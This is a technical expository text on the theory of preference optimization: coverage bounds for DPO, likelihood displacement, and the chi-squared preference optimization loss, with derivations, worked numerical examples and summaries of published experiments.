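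where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor. In a hard case, the base policy nearly always writes the same response, while the target writes all $d$ responses about equally often. Most of the draws therefore say little about the responses that the learner needs to tell apart.

If $C$ is 100,000 and there are ten responses, reaching a KL of 0.01 takes on the order of 10 million pairs. The bound applies to every method that uses only these pairs, including DPO, two-stage training and pessimistic algorithms. If a different model supplied the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage of the target instead of the base policy's. The theorem does not apply to methods that collect new labels as the policy improves, and Kim and colleagues prove that such a method can converge much faster.

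The lower bound is compatible with single-policy guarantees because the goals differ. Kim and colleagues require the learner to recover the target policy, which the data may cover badly. A single-policy guarantee is weak when the data cover its target badly, but the learner can still match other policies that the data cover well. The bound is also a worst case over targets and base policies, so a particular dataset may be much easier to learn from.

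### Are the coefficients too large to be useful?

The global coverage coefficient $C_{\text{glo}}$ is defined over all possible texts, which makes it too large to be informative about real models. There are about $10^{249}$ strings of 53 tokens, so under any reference policy the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-249}$. If training could return any distribution, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least $10^{249}$, and no dataset could make $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ small.

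The coverage coefficient is still too large to be useful when it is computed for the trained policy alone. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the $L_1$ coefficient is at least the reverse KL. Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter DPO model to summarize Reddit posts and measured an average reverse KL of about 45 nats. Its $L_1$ coefficient was therefore at least $e^{45}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$, while the dataset had 92,900 training pairs. A guarantee based on that coefficient is too weak to rule out complete failure, yet the model's summaries had a 42% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

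So density ratios can't explain why the model did as well as it did. They are more useful for comparing methods. For example, they show that RLHF with bounded rewards keeps a guarantee in cases where DPO has none, and that a small $\beta$ weakens this guarantee exponentially. These guarantees are for the worst case, so a method with a weaker one can still do better on a particular task.

Feature coverage is a more plausible explanation, because a model can learn about a new summary from similar ones that annotators compared. With suitable features, the coefficient can be small even when every long response has a tiny probability. But the theorems assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in them, whereas a language model's internal features change during training. A small coefficient also doesn't help if the features omit something people care about. In the case of responses with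 worked examples, a rare response could contain one and still be wrong, and the feature coefficient would be 0.99 whether the response was right or wrong.

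## Generalization from labeled to unlabeled responses

When DPO trains a network to prefer one summary to another, it adjusts parameters that the network also uses to write every other summary. Training therefore also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared. Which of these responses become more likely depends on the model's features and the optimizer, and we can't tell from the labels alone whether people would prefer them.

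### How a label reaches other responses

A single gradient step shows the mechanism. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the model's parameters, which is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ on the DPO loss for one pair changes the log-probability of any response $y$ by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g(y)\cdot g(y_w)-g(y)\cdot g(y_l)\big],$$

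where $m$ is the pair's margin. A response gains if the changes that favor it overlap more with those that favor the chosen response than with those that favor the rejected one. The formula is for plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each parameter's step, which changes the overlaps and can send probability elsewhere.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose the policy can change only through one feature, whose value is 1 for A and 0 for B. Let $\beta = 1$. Three of four annotators preferred A, so the best fit multiplies A's odds against B by 3. The same fit multiplies C's odds against B by $3^f$, where $f$ is the feature's value for C.

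| C's feature value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

All four policies make A five times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. For any given $f$, only one policy is best. The comparisons leave one dimension free, and the model removes it by treating C as having a certain amount of whatever distinguishes A from B. In the last row, A's probability is below the 0.5 it had under the reference policy, even though annotators preferred A.

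A gradient step on labeled responses can change an unlabeled response's probability even in a model without shared features, because probabilities must sum to one. With a separate score for each response, the probability of the unlabeled response C fell from 0.20 to 0.16. Yet *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both state that a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the data distribution never produces that response. In the first paper's formula, the change in a response's log-probability depends on the square of its own gradient, with no term for its overlap with other responses. The theorems are better read as meaning that the loss provides no direct signal for an unlabeled response.

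Kim, Bai and colleagues tested their prediction on a language model. After one training step on a single preference pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most other responses hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, through which the update for one response affects others. The rest of their theory uses a simplified model without such similarities.

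### An example where both labeled responses fall

Song and colleagues argue that such a loss can be desirable. They again use their example of three responses with feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and annotators compare only the first two. Both the policy's scores and the true reward are linear in the features.

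Suppose the second response's reward is higher than the first's by 1, and $\beta=1$. Because the features change in equal steps from the first response to the second and from the second to the third, a linear policy that fits the labels must give the third response an implicit reward higher by another 1. The probabilities are proportional to $1$, $e$ and $e^2$:

$$\pi(y_1)=0.09,\qquad \pi(y_2)=0.24,\qquad \pi(y_3)=0.67.$$

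Both labeled responses have lost probability, including the one annotators preferred. If each response had its own score, plain gradient descent on the same labels would have raised the preferred response's probability to 0.51 and lowered the third response's to 0.31.

This follows from the gradient formula, in which $g(y)$ for a linear policy is the response's feature vector minus the policy's average feature vector. The average starts at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is also the second response's feature vector, so $g(y_2)$ is initially zero. The first step lowers the first response's probability, raises the third's, and leaves the second's almost unchanged. As the average moves towards the third response's features, the second response begins to lose probability. If annotators had preferred the first response, the first would have gained instead of the third, but the second would still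 have lost probability because it lies halfway between them.

(The reward that Song and colleagues print for this example doesn't match their description. It has weights of 10 and 1, which give the three responses rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1 and make the first one best. DPO would then raise the first response. Their statement that both labeled responses fall and the third rises needs the weights in the opposite order, in which case the third response gets 98.9% of the probability at $\beta=1$.)

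If the reward is linear, the new policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, which rises from 1.00 to 1.31 with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the third response's reward is instead −1, as might happen if the feature were length and quality declined beyond a certain point, the objective falls from 0 to −0.69. Training improves on the reference only if the third response's reward is above 1.07, slightly higher than the reward of the response annotators preferred.

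A small number of comparisons between the second and third responses would distinguish these cases. Annotators would choose the third response about 73% of the time if the reward is linear, and about 12% of the time if that response has a reward of −1.

The same numbers can apply to a safety failure in which the first response is a curt refusal of a dangerous request, the second is a polite refusal, and the third is a helpful answer. Annotators prefer the polite refusal to the curt one. If the model's features place the three responses on a line, with the polite refusal in the middle, the model learns to comply 67% of the time.

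### Simulations with and without shared features

Song and colleagues simulated the favorable case with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 99 feature vectors at random, each scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, and gave the last response the vector $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The reward had a weight of 5 on the first feature and random weights between −2 and 2 on the others, so the last response was the best. They labeled 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses. These 50 vary in all 16 feature directions, so they provide good feature coverage even though the best response isn't among them.

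During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while the probability of the best response rose. The same happened in two-stage training with a reward model and a reverse KL penalty. The fall in log-probability is therefore not specific to DPO, and a reverse KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent it.

In the simulation, the reward was exactly linear in the policy's features, so we can't infer from the results whether a language model's features would work as well.

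Song and colleagues report that in their simulation with 500 unrelated responses, the unlabeled ones also gained probability, and DPO could favor a poor unlabeled response over the best one. It would be hard to tell this simulation from the one with shared features by looking only at the total probabilities of the labeled and unlabeled responses.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the probability of preferred responses. Some researchers use a stronger definition. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses to zero, and cites eleven papers that report it.

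Some decline is a mathematical necessity. An explanation that Song and colleagues discuss assumes that the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference policy's own responses. This is roughly true when developers first fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses, as in the dialogue experiment in the original DPO paper. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

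which is negative for every policy that differs from the reference. Any training, good or bad, makes the reference's typical responses less likely on average in this sense.

Song and colleagues find it more natural to assume that the reference wrote both responses in each pair. The average log-probability over chosen and rejected responses together then has to fall, but that of the chosen responses can still rise. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy when C is as good as B has probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The average log-probability of the reference's responses falls by 0.14, although A becomes more likely. Under this assumption, a decline in the combined average is no evidence of a fault, but a decline in the chosen responses needs another explanation.

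### Why the chosen response falls

Several papers blame pairs whose two responses are similar. The gradient formula suggests why. For the chosen response itself, the bracket becomes

$$g(y_w)\cdot g(y_w)-g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l).$$

The chosen response's log-probability rises if the two responses have little in common, because the second term is then small. If their gradients point in nearly the same direction and the rejected response's gradient is longer, the second term is larger than the first and the chosen response's log-probability falls. The step still increases the margin, because the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

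*Unintentional Unalignment* uses this intuition to score each pair by its centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. The score is based on the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it uses to compute the next token. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on subsets of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compared CHES with edit distance and a simpler measure of embedding similarity. They report that CHES identifies the pairs that contribute most to displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier papers also attributed displacement to pairs of similar responses but measured similarity in different ways, so they may not identify the same pairs.

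A second explanation concerns the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* refers to a "squeezing effect" that arises when training lowers the probability of a rejected response. Once two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text. At a position that only the rejected response reaches, the loss lowers the probability of the rejected token without directly raising that of any other token.

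Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rejected response contains the third. A gradient step that lowers the third token's log-probability reduces its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The first token gains probability, while the second loses some even though it appears in no rejected response. Repeated over many positions, such steps would concentrate probability on the tokens that were already most likely.

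*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* argues that work on training dynamics overlooks the loss itself. DPO's gradient has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, which approaches zero as the margin $m$ grows, whatever the probabilities of the two responses are. If the chosen response has become rare by then, little gradient remains to make it likely again. This explains why displacement can persist but not why it starts, so it complements the explanations based on similarity and squeezing, which account for the direction in which the probabilities move.

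The paper also shows that, if its full label-free regularizer were applied to every possible response, a policy that can represent any distribution would give every unlabeled response the same multiple of its reference probability. Responses that win more often than they lose in the data would have a higher multiple, and those that lose more often would have a lower one. This removes the freedom over unlabeled responses by assuming that labels carry no information about them. In Song and colleagues' example, it would prevent the unlabeled response from overtaking the preferred one, even if the unlabeled response is better.

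### A small network in which the gain is temporary

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe displacement as three linked stages. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to unseen ones. They begin with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio between them is

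$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.006, the derivative for the rejected response is 100 times as large as for the chosen one. When $\beta$ is below 1 and the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response goes to infinity while the derivative for the chosen one goes to zero.

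The imbalance depends partly on whether the loss is differentiated with respect to probabilities or log-probabilities. Training changes a network's parameters, which affect log-probabilities more directly than probabilities. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives have the same size, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and both vanish as the margin $m$ grows, so the ratio alone can't explain why the chosen response should become less likely. Yan and colleagues also rely on the earlier explanation from similarity, that chosen and rejected responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's.

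A simulation tested the account on a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were used as chosen, four as rejected, and two appeared in no pair. The chosen responses gained probability at first, but later in the 2,000 training epochs they lost probability along with the rejected ones, and the two unseen responses gained it. An ideal annotator labeled the pairs, so the labels never contradicted each other and larger margins kept lowering the loss. The simulation doesn't show how soon the decline would start with noisy labels.

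The starting probabilities also mattered. Yan and colleagues used a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate responses the model itself would write, and 0.02 for responses from elsewhere. When both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the best response's probability peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen responses gained very little probability. They explain that a rejected response with a higher starting probability takes longer to become negligible, which leaves more time for useful training. This is a reason to expect problems with datasets in which other models wrote both responses, such as the Olmo 3 pairs, though an experiment on a network with ten responses can't measure how large those problems would be.

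### Where the probability goes in language models

In the clearest harmful case, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses. We know where much of the probability went in this case because the researchers examined what the trained model wrote as well as the likelihoods of the labeled responses.

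Removing pairs with a high length-adjusted CHES score prevented the failure, which adds to the evidence that pairs of similar responses caused it. If displacement had been helpful extrapolation from those pairs, removing them should have made the model worse.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead reports that probability concentrates on outputs in which the model already has high confidence, while chosen and rejected responses both become less likely and responses that were already improbable fall disproportionately. This matches the squeezing explanation and the earlier finding in *Stable Preference Optimization* that a likely response outside the pairs became even more likely. It differs from the extreme policies that minimize the loss in theory, which can put probability on gibberish. A model that starts with sensible responses and concentrates on the most likely ones may still write good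 text, but with less variety.

Mathematics and reasoning seem more vulnerable to this displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on such tasks, and points out that only a few responses to these problems are correct. When a chosen response loses probability, a similar summary may be just as good, but most texts that resemble a chosen proof contain a mistake. The same amount of displacement can therefore be harmless for summaries and harmful for proofs.

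### Which properties of the data matter

Similarity between the two responses isn't the only property of the data that could matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* assumes that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the population loss is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

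For a response that neither distribution produces, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the formula gives no answer.

The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. At $\beta=1$, if the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to $\pi=\pi_w$, so DPO imitates the chosen responses. In the experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the model when the rejected ones were fixed, and they also helped when the quality gap within pairs stayed the same. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference when the chosen ones were fixed. The paper therefore attributes the benefit of a wide gap mainly to the better chosen responses that usually come with it.

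Kim, Bai and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled responses from the reference model, used a reward model to select the best one for each prompt, and replaced the original chosen response with it. The model trained on the improved pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against the one trained on the original pairs.

However, imitation describes DPO poorly at the usual small values of $\beta$. Suppose the rejected responses come from the reference, which writes short, medium and long answers 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, while the chosen responses are 30% short, 40% medium and 30% long. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises each ratio of chosen to rejected frequency to the tenth power, and the best policy writes long answers 99.99% of the time, though only 30% of the chosen responses were long. The policy favors whatever is most overrepresented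 among the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, which needn't be what made the chosen responses good.

This complicates the advice to improve the chosen responses and pay less attention to the rejected ones. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct preferences, and their refusal experiment shows that the relation between the two responses can determine whether training works. A high-quality chosen response won't help much if the rejected one is nearly identical to it, so the two recommendations are compatible if the datasets in the first set of experiments contained few pairs with overlapping gradients.

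### Telling helpful extrapolation from harmful displacement

Both accounts predict that the chosen responses can lose probability and that unlabeled ones gain it, so the direction of these changes doesn't show which account is right. The size of the decline may be informative, however. In the summarization experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the chosen summaries became less likely with either loss, but the decline was milder with the squared loss, which also avoided the collapse in quality.

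A more informative test is to sample from the trained model and have annotators compare the new responses with the original chosen ones. If training has extrapolated correctly, the new responses should win more than half the time. If training has merely moved probability away from the labeled responses, the new ones should do no better against the chosen responses than the reference model's did. The judge needs to be independent of the preference data. The implicit reward is unsuitable because it is high for any response that training has made more likely.

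The comparison also has to cover the kinds of prompts on which a failure would matter. A model's answers to ordinary questions can improve while its refusals get worse, and an average win rate could hide this. Evaluators can check directly whether the model refuses a request or solves a math problem correctly. They usually have no such check for open-ended writing, so they need to collect new labels to judge the new responses.

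## Chi-squared preference optimization

A developer who can't collect new labels for the trained model's responses may prefer a method that moves little probability to responses the data barely cover. Huang and colleagues designed chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) to do this. It changes one function in the DPO loss, so that a high estimated reward on a rare response raises that response's probability far less than under DPO.

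### A penalty that measures coverage

The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{C}^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so penalizing this divergence is the same as penalizing the $L_1$ coverage coefficient. The square root of that coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow between the reference's responses and the policy's. A chi-squared penalty is therefore large whenever the reward estimate could be badly wrong for the policy, which isn't true of reverse KL.

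In the earlier example, a response's probability rises from one in a million to 0.1. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty for this change is 0.11 units of reward. The chi-squared divergence is about 5,000, so its penalty is about 500 units. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reward estimate could make the change worthwhile.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation follows DPO's, with a different penalty. Fix a prompt and write $z(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the density ratio. If the penalty were chi-squared alone, the best policy would satisfy

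$$r(y)=\beta\,(z(y)-1)+\lambda$$

for every response to which it gives positive probability, where $\lambda$ is the same for all responses and makes the probabilities sum to one. We could then read reward differences off the density ratios, as DPO does.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty can give a response zero probability even when the reference doesn't, and the equation fails there. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and $\beta=0.1$. If their rewards differ by 0.2 or more, the best policy gives the worse one zero probability. Differences of 0.5 and 1 therefore lead to the same policy, so we can't recover the difference from the policy.

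Huang and colleagues solve this by adding a KL penalty with the same weight $\beta$. The condition becomes

$$r(y)=\beta\,\phi(z(y))+\lambda,\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

As $z$ approaches zero, $\log z$ goes to minus infinity, so every finite reward now corresponds to a positive probability. In the example with two responses, the worse one gets 4% of the probability when the rewards differ by 0.5 and 0.03% when they differ by 1. Any positive weight on the KL term up to $\beta$, however small, makes the formula valid and changes the guarantee only by a constant factor.

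The constant $\lambda$ cancels when we compare two responses, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. Substituting the reward differences into the Bradley-Terry model gives the χPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_{w,i})-\beta\phi(z_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

Here $z_{w,i}$ and $z_{l,i}$ are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and true rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Clipping replaces any margin above $2R$ with $2R$ and any below $-2R$ with $-2R$. True rewards differ by at most $R$, so clipping doesn't prevent the loss from fitting their differences.

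Replacing $\phi(z)$ with $\log z$ and removing the clipping gives the DPO loss. Unlike DPO's margin, χPO's margin changes when both responses' probabilities are scaled by the same factor. If the chosen response's density ratio is 1.27 and the rejected one's is 0.73, the margin at $\beta=1$ is 1.10. Halving both probabilities reduces it to 0.83, which increases the loss.

This effect mostly disappears once both responses are much less likely than under the reference. If their density ratios are 0.1 and 0.01, the linear terms contribute only 0.09 to the difference in $\phi$, while the logarithms contribute 2.30, so the loss is nearly the same as DPO's. This case matters because both labeled responses often lose probability during DPO training. When training starts from the reference, where both ratios are 1, χPO's first gradient step is the same as that of DPO with twice the $\beta$.

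### How far a wrong reward can move the policy

Suppose the rewards range from 0 to $R$. Density ratios average 1 under the reference, so the smallest is at most 1 and its $\phi$ is at most $\phi(1)=1$. For the policy that maximizes the objective with both penalties, the values of $\phi$ for two responses differ by at most $R/\beta$. The largest density ratio therefore satisfies

$$z_{\max}\le z_{\max}+\log z_{\max}\le 1+\frac{R}{\beta}.$$

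With the KL penalty alone, the corresponding limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. The two limits are close when $\beta$ is large, but not at the values developers use.

| $\beta$, with $R=1$ | Limit with KL alone | Limit with chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.01 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 101 |

In an earlier example, the implicit reward of a one-in-a-million response was 1.16 too high, and at $\beta=0.1$ the DPO policy wrote it 10% of the time. With the same error, the χPO policy writes it about once in 100,000 attempts.

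The limit also restricts what the policy can gain when the reward estimate is right. Even if the rare response were much better than everything else, a policy trained with χPO would hardly ever produce it at this $\beta$.

### The guarantee

Let $v(\pi)$ be the policy's average true reward, with no penalty subtracted. Theorem 3.1 assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that both responses in each of the $n$ pairs are samples from the reference. The set of policies the network can represent, $\Pi$, must include the best policy under the mixed penalty. For every policy in $\Pi$, the implicit rewards $\beta\phi(z)$ of any two responses to a prompt must differ by at most some number $V$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

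$$v(\pi^*)-v(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}L}{n}}+\beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}L}{\beta n},\qquad L=\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta},$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once, where $\lesssim$ omits constant factors. With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi^*$, only the first term remains. This is a single-policy guarantee, since the coverage of the trained policy doesn't appear in it.

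The proof begins with the implicit reward $\hat r(y)=\beta\phi(\hat\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Minimizing the loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of a reward model, so with enough pairs the differences in $\hat r$ are accurate for responses from the reference. Let $s$ be their root-mean-square error, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For a response from another policy $\pi$ compared with one from the reference, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error to $s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}$. (The full proof has an extra factor of order $V/R$ here because of the clipping.)

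So far, the argument would work for DPO too. What makes χPO different is that its policy maximizes the objective with the chi-squared penalty when $\hat r$ is the reward. This holds because $\hat r$ satisfies the condition $r=\beta\phi(z)+\lambda$ with $\lambda=0$. The loss has no separate penalty term, but the policy behaves as if someone had trained a reward model and then optimized it under the penalty. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on that objective,

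$$v(\pi^*)-v(\hat\pi)\le \Big[s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}+\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi^*)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*)\Big]+\Big[s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}}-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)\Big],$$

where both divergences are from the reference.

Training determines $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$, which could be enormous. But $D_{\chi^2}(\hat\pi)$ equals $(\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}-1)/2$, so the second bracket is a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}}$ minus a multiple of $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$, plus a constant, and it can't exceed $s^2/(2\beta)+\beta/2$ however large the coefficient is. With a KL penalty the bracket has no such limit, because the coverage coefficient can be enormous even when the reverse KL is modest.

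(The proof in the appendix also uses the inequality $\mathrm{KL}\le D_{\chi^2}$, which isn't always true. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy always writes the first, the KL is 0.69 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.5. The main text of the paper gives the correct inequality, $\mathrm{KL}\le 2D_{\chi^2}$, and using it changes only a constant.)

The term $\beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ in the theorem is the loss from staying too close to the reference, and the last term, proportional to $1/\beta$, bounds the loss from exploiting errors in the estimated reward.

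The chi-squared penalty measures distance from the reference model, so it measures coverage only if the reference model wrote the compared responses. Two Qwen models wrote the responses in the Olmo 3 pairs, so a response could be common under the reference model but absent from the data, and χPO's penalty wouldn't discourage it.

### Reward range and the choice of beta

The factor $e^{2R}$ comes from the Bradley-Terry curve, which flattens at large reward differences. The higher-reward response is preferred 99.3% of the time when the difference is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10, so telling these cases apart takes many labels. The factor is 7.4 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=5$. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the factor, so increasing $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by nearly nine million, not counting any change in $V$. Huang and colleagues call the factor an intrinsic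 feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees have it. It doesn't grow as $\beta$ shrinks, unlike the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ from KL regularization.

The bound is far too loose to predict how a real model will perform. Take favorable values of $R=1$, $V=2$ and $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}=2$, about 1,100 candidate policies, and a 5% chance of failure. With the constants in the appendix and the best $\beta$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes more than two billion pairs.

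The best $\beta$ depends on the coverage of the comparison policy, and nobody knows in advance which well-covered policy is best. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids this problem, but the bound then grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ rather than its square root. When the policies come from a set of bounded reward functions, Huang and colleagues prove that some $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but they say it is unclear how to find it from the data. In practice, a developer would have to try several values and collect new judgments of samples from the resulting models.

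### Four responses, two of them unseen

The example with $a_0$ to $a_3$ from the discussion of coverage shows what the guarantee achieves. The safe choice, $a_0$, has a reward of 0.5, and the learner has swapped the rewards of two unseen responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, whose true rewards are 1 and 0.

With $n=10{,}000$, the reference writes $a_2$ once in 20,000 attempts. The table gives each policy's probability for $a_2$ and the reward it loses compared with always writing $a_0$.

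| $\beta$ | χPO: probability of $a_2$ | χPO: loss | DPO: probability of $a_2$ | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.001 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.012 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=0.01$, DPO multiplies the odds of $a_2$ against $a_0$ by $e^{50}$ and loses the whole 0.5. Huang and colleagues bound χPO's probability of $a_2$ by $1/(\beta n)$, which is 0.01 here, and the exact value is about a quarter of that. The inequality in the proof sketch gives an upper bound of 0.06 on χPO's loss, about 50 times the actual loss. The χPO loss is larger at both ends of the table, at $\beta=0.1$ because the policy still writes $a_3$ (reward 0) 4% of the time, and at $\beta=0.001$ because it writes $a_2$ too often.

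DPO does slightly better than χPO at $\beta=0.1$, so this example alone doesn't show that DPO fails for every $\beta$. The more elaborate construction adds a second prompt, where $a_0$ is again best but its reward is only $\log 2/(2\log n)$ above the others', or 0.038 for $n=10{,}000$. If $\beta$ is large enough to keep DPO away from $a_2$ on the first prompt, it is too large for DPO to act on this small difference on the second. Averaged over the two prompts, DPO loses at least 0.0127 whatever its $\beta$, while χPO loses 0.0025 at $\beta=0.01$. As $n$ grows, DPO's smallest loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log n$, whereas the guaranteed upper bound on χPO's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

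These comparisons assume that the learner chose the wrong reward function. If it had chosen the right one, DPO at $\beta=0.01$ would have produced the excellent response $a_1$ almost every time and earned a reward of 1, while χPO would have earned 0.501. Both functions fit the data equally well, so the learner might choose either with equal probability. DPO would then earn either 0 or 1, χPO would earn about 0.5 in either case, and their average rewards would be the same. χPO avoids the risk of earning 0 but gives up the chance of earning 1. The case for χPO is stronger when training can search through many unseen responses, because the highest estimated rewards are then more likely to be overestimates.

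Huang and colleagues also connect the example to likelihood displacement. When $\beta$ is small, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the usually preferred $a_0$. This happens because the learner is limited to two reward functions and extrapolates from them to the unseen $a_2$. At $\beta=0.01$, χPO raises the probability of $a_0$ from 0.5 to 0.998.

### What the loss leaves free

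χPO's loss still contains only labeled responses. In the example with A, B and C, where A won three of four comparisons with B, the loss at $\beta=1$ is lowest when $\phi(z_A)-\phi(z_B)=\log3$. That is one equation, as in DPO, and it can be satisfied for any probability of C between 0 and 1.

| A | B | C | χPO loss | Implicit reward of C minus that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.735 | 0.264 | 0.001 | 0.562 | −7.1 |
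| 0.636 | 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.562 | −1.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.562 | 11.2 |

The policy in the middle row is best under the mixed penalty if C is as good as B. The policy in the last row has the same loss but nearly always writes C. Clipping doesn't rule out this policy, because the loss clips only the margin between A and B.

The assumption that no two implicit rewards differ by more than $V$ excludes the policy in the last row, where the implicit rewards of C and B differ by 12.3. If $V$ is 2, C's probability must be between 0.09 and 0.31, whereas KL regularization with rewards between −1 and 1 allowed anything from 0.04 to 0.45.

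With a smaller $\beta$, the assumption barely limits C's probability in this example. At $\beta=0.1$ and $V=2$, that probability can be as high as 0.97, because the density ratio can rise to about 21, while C's ratio can't exceed 5 even if its probability were 1. The limit becomes important when C is rare. Suppose the reference gives C a probability of 0.0002 and divides the rest between A and B in their original ratio. With the same $\beta$ and range of implicit rewards, C's probability can reach 0.72 under a log link but only 0.002 under χPO's link.

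So the new link function helps, but only together with a limit on the implicit rewards of every response, including unlabeled ones. If a developer could impose the same limit $V$ on DPO, density ratios could still be as large as $e^{V/\beta}$, while under χPO they would be at most $1+V/\beta$.

### Can a developer bound the implicit rewards?

The assumption that every policy in the class has density ratios below about $V/\beta$ means that the data cover all of them to some extent. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild, because any set of bounded reward functions generates a class of policies that satisfies it. They also show that relying on this all-policy coverage alone would give a weaker guarantee than the theorem. With $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the error would fall as $n^{-1/4}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$.

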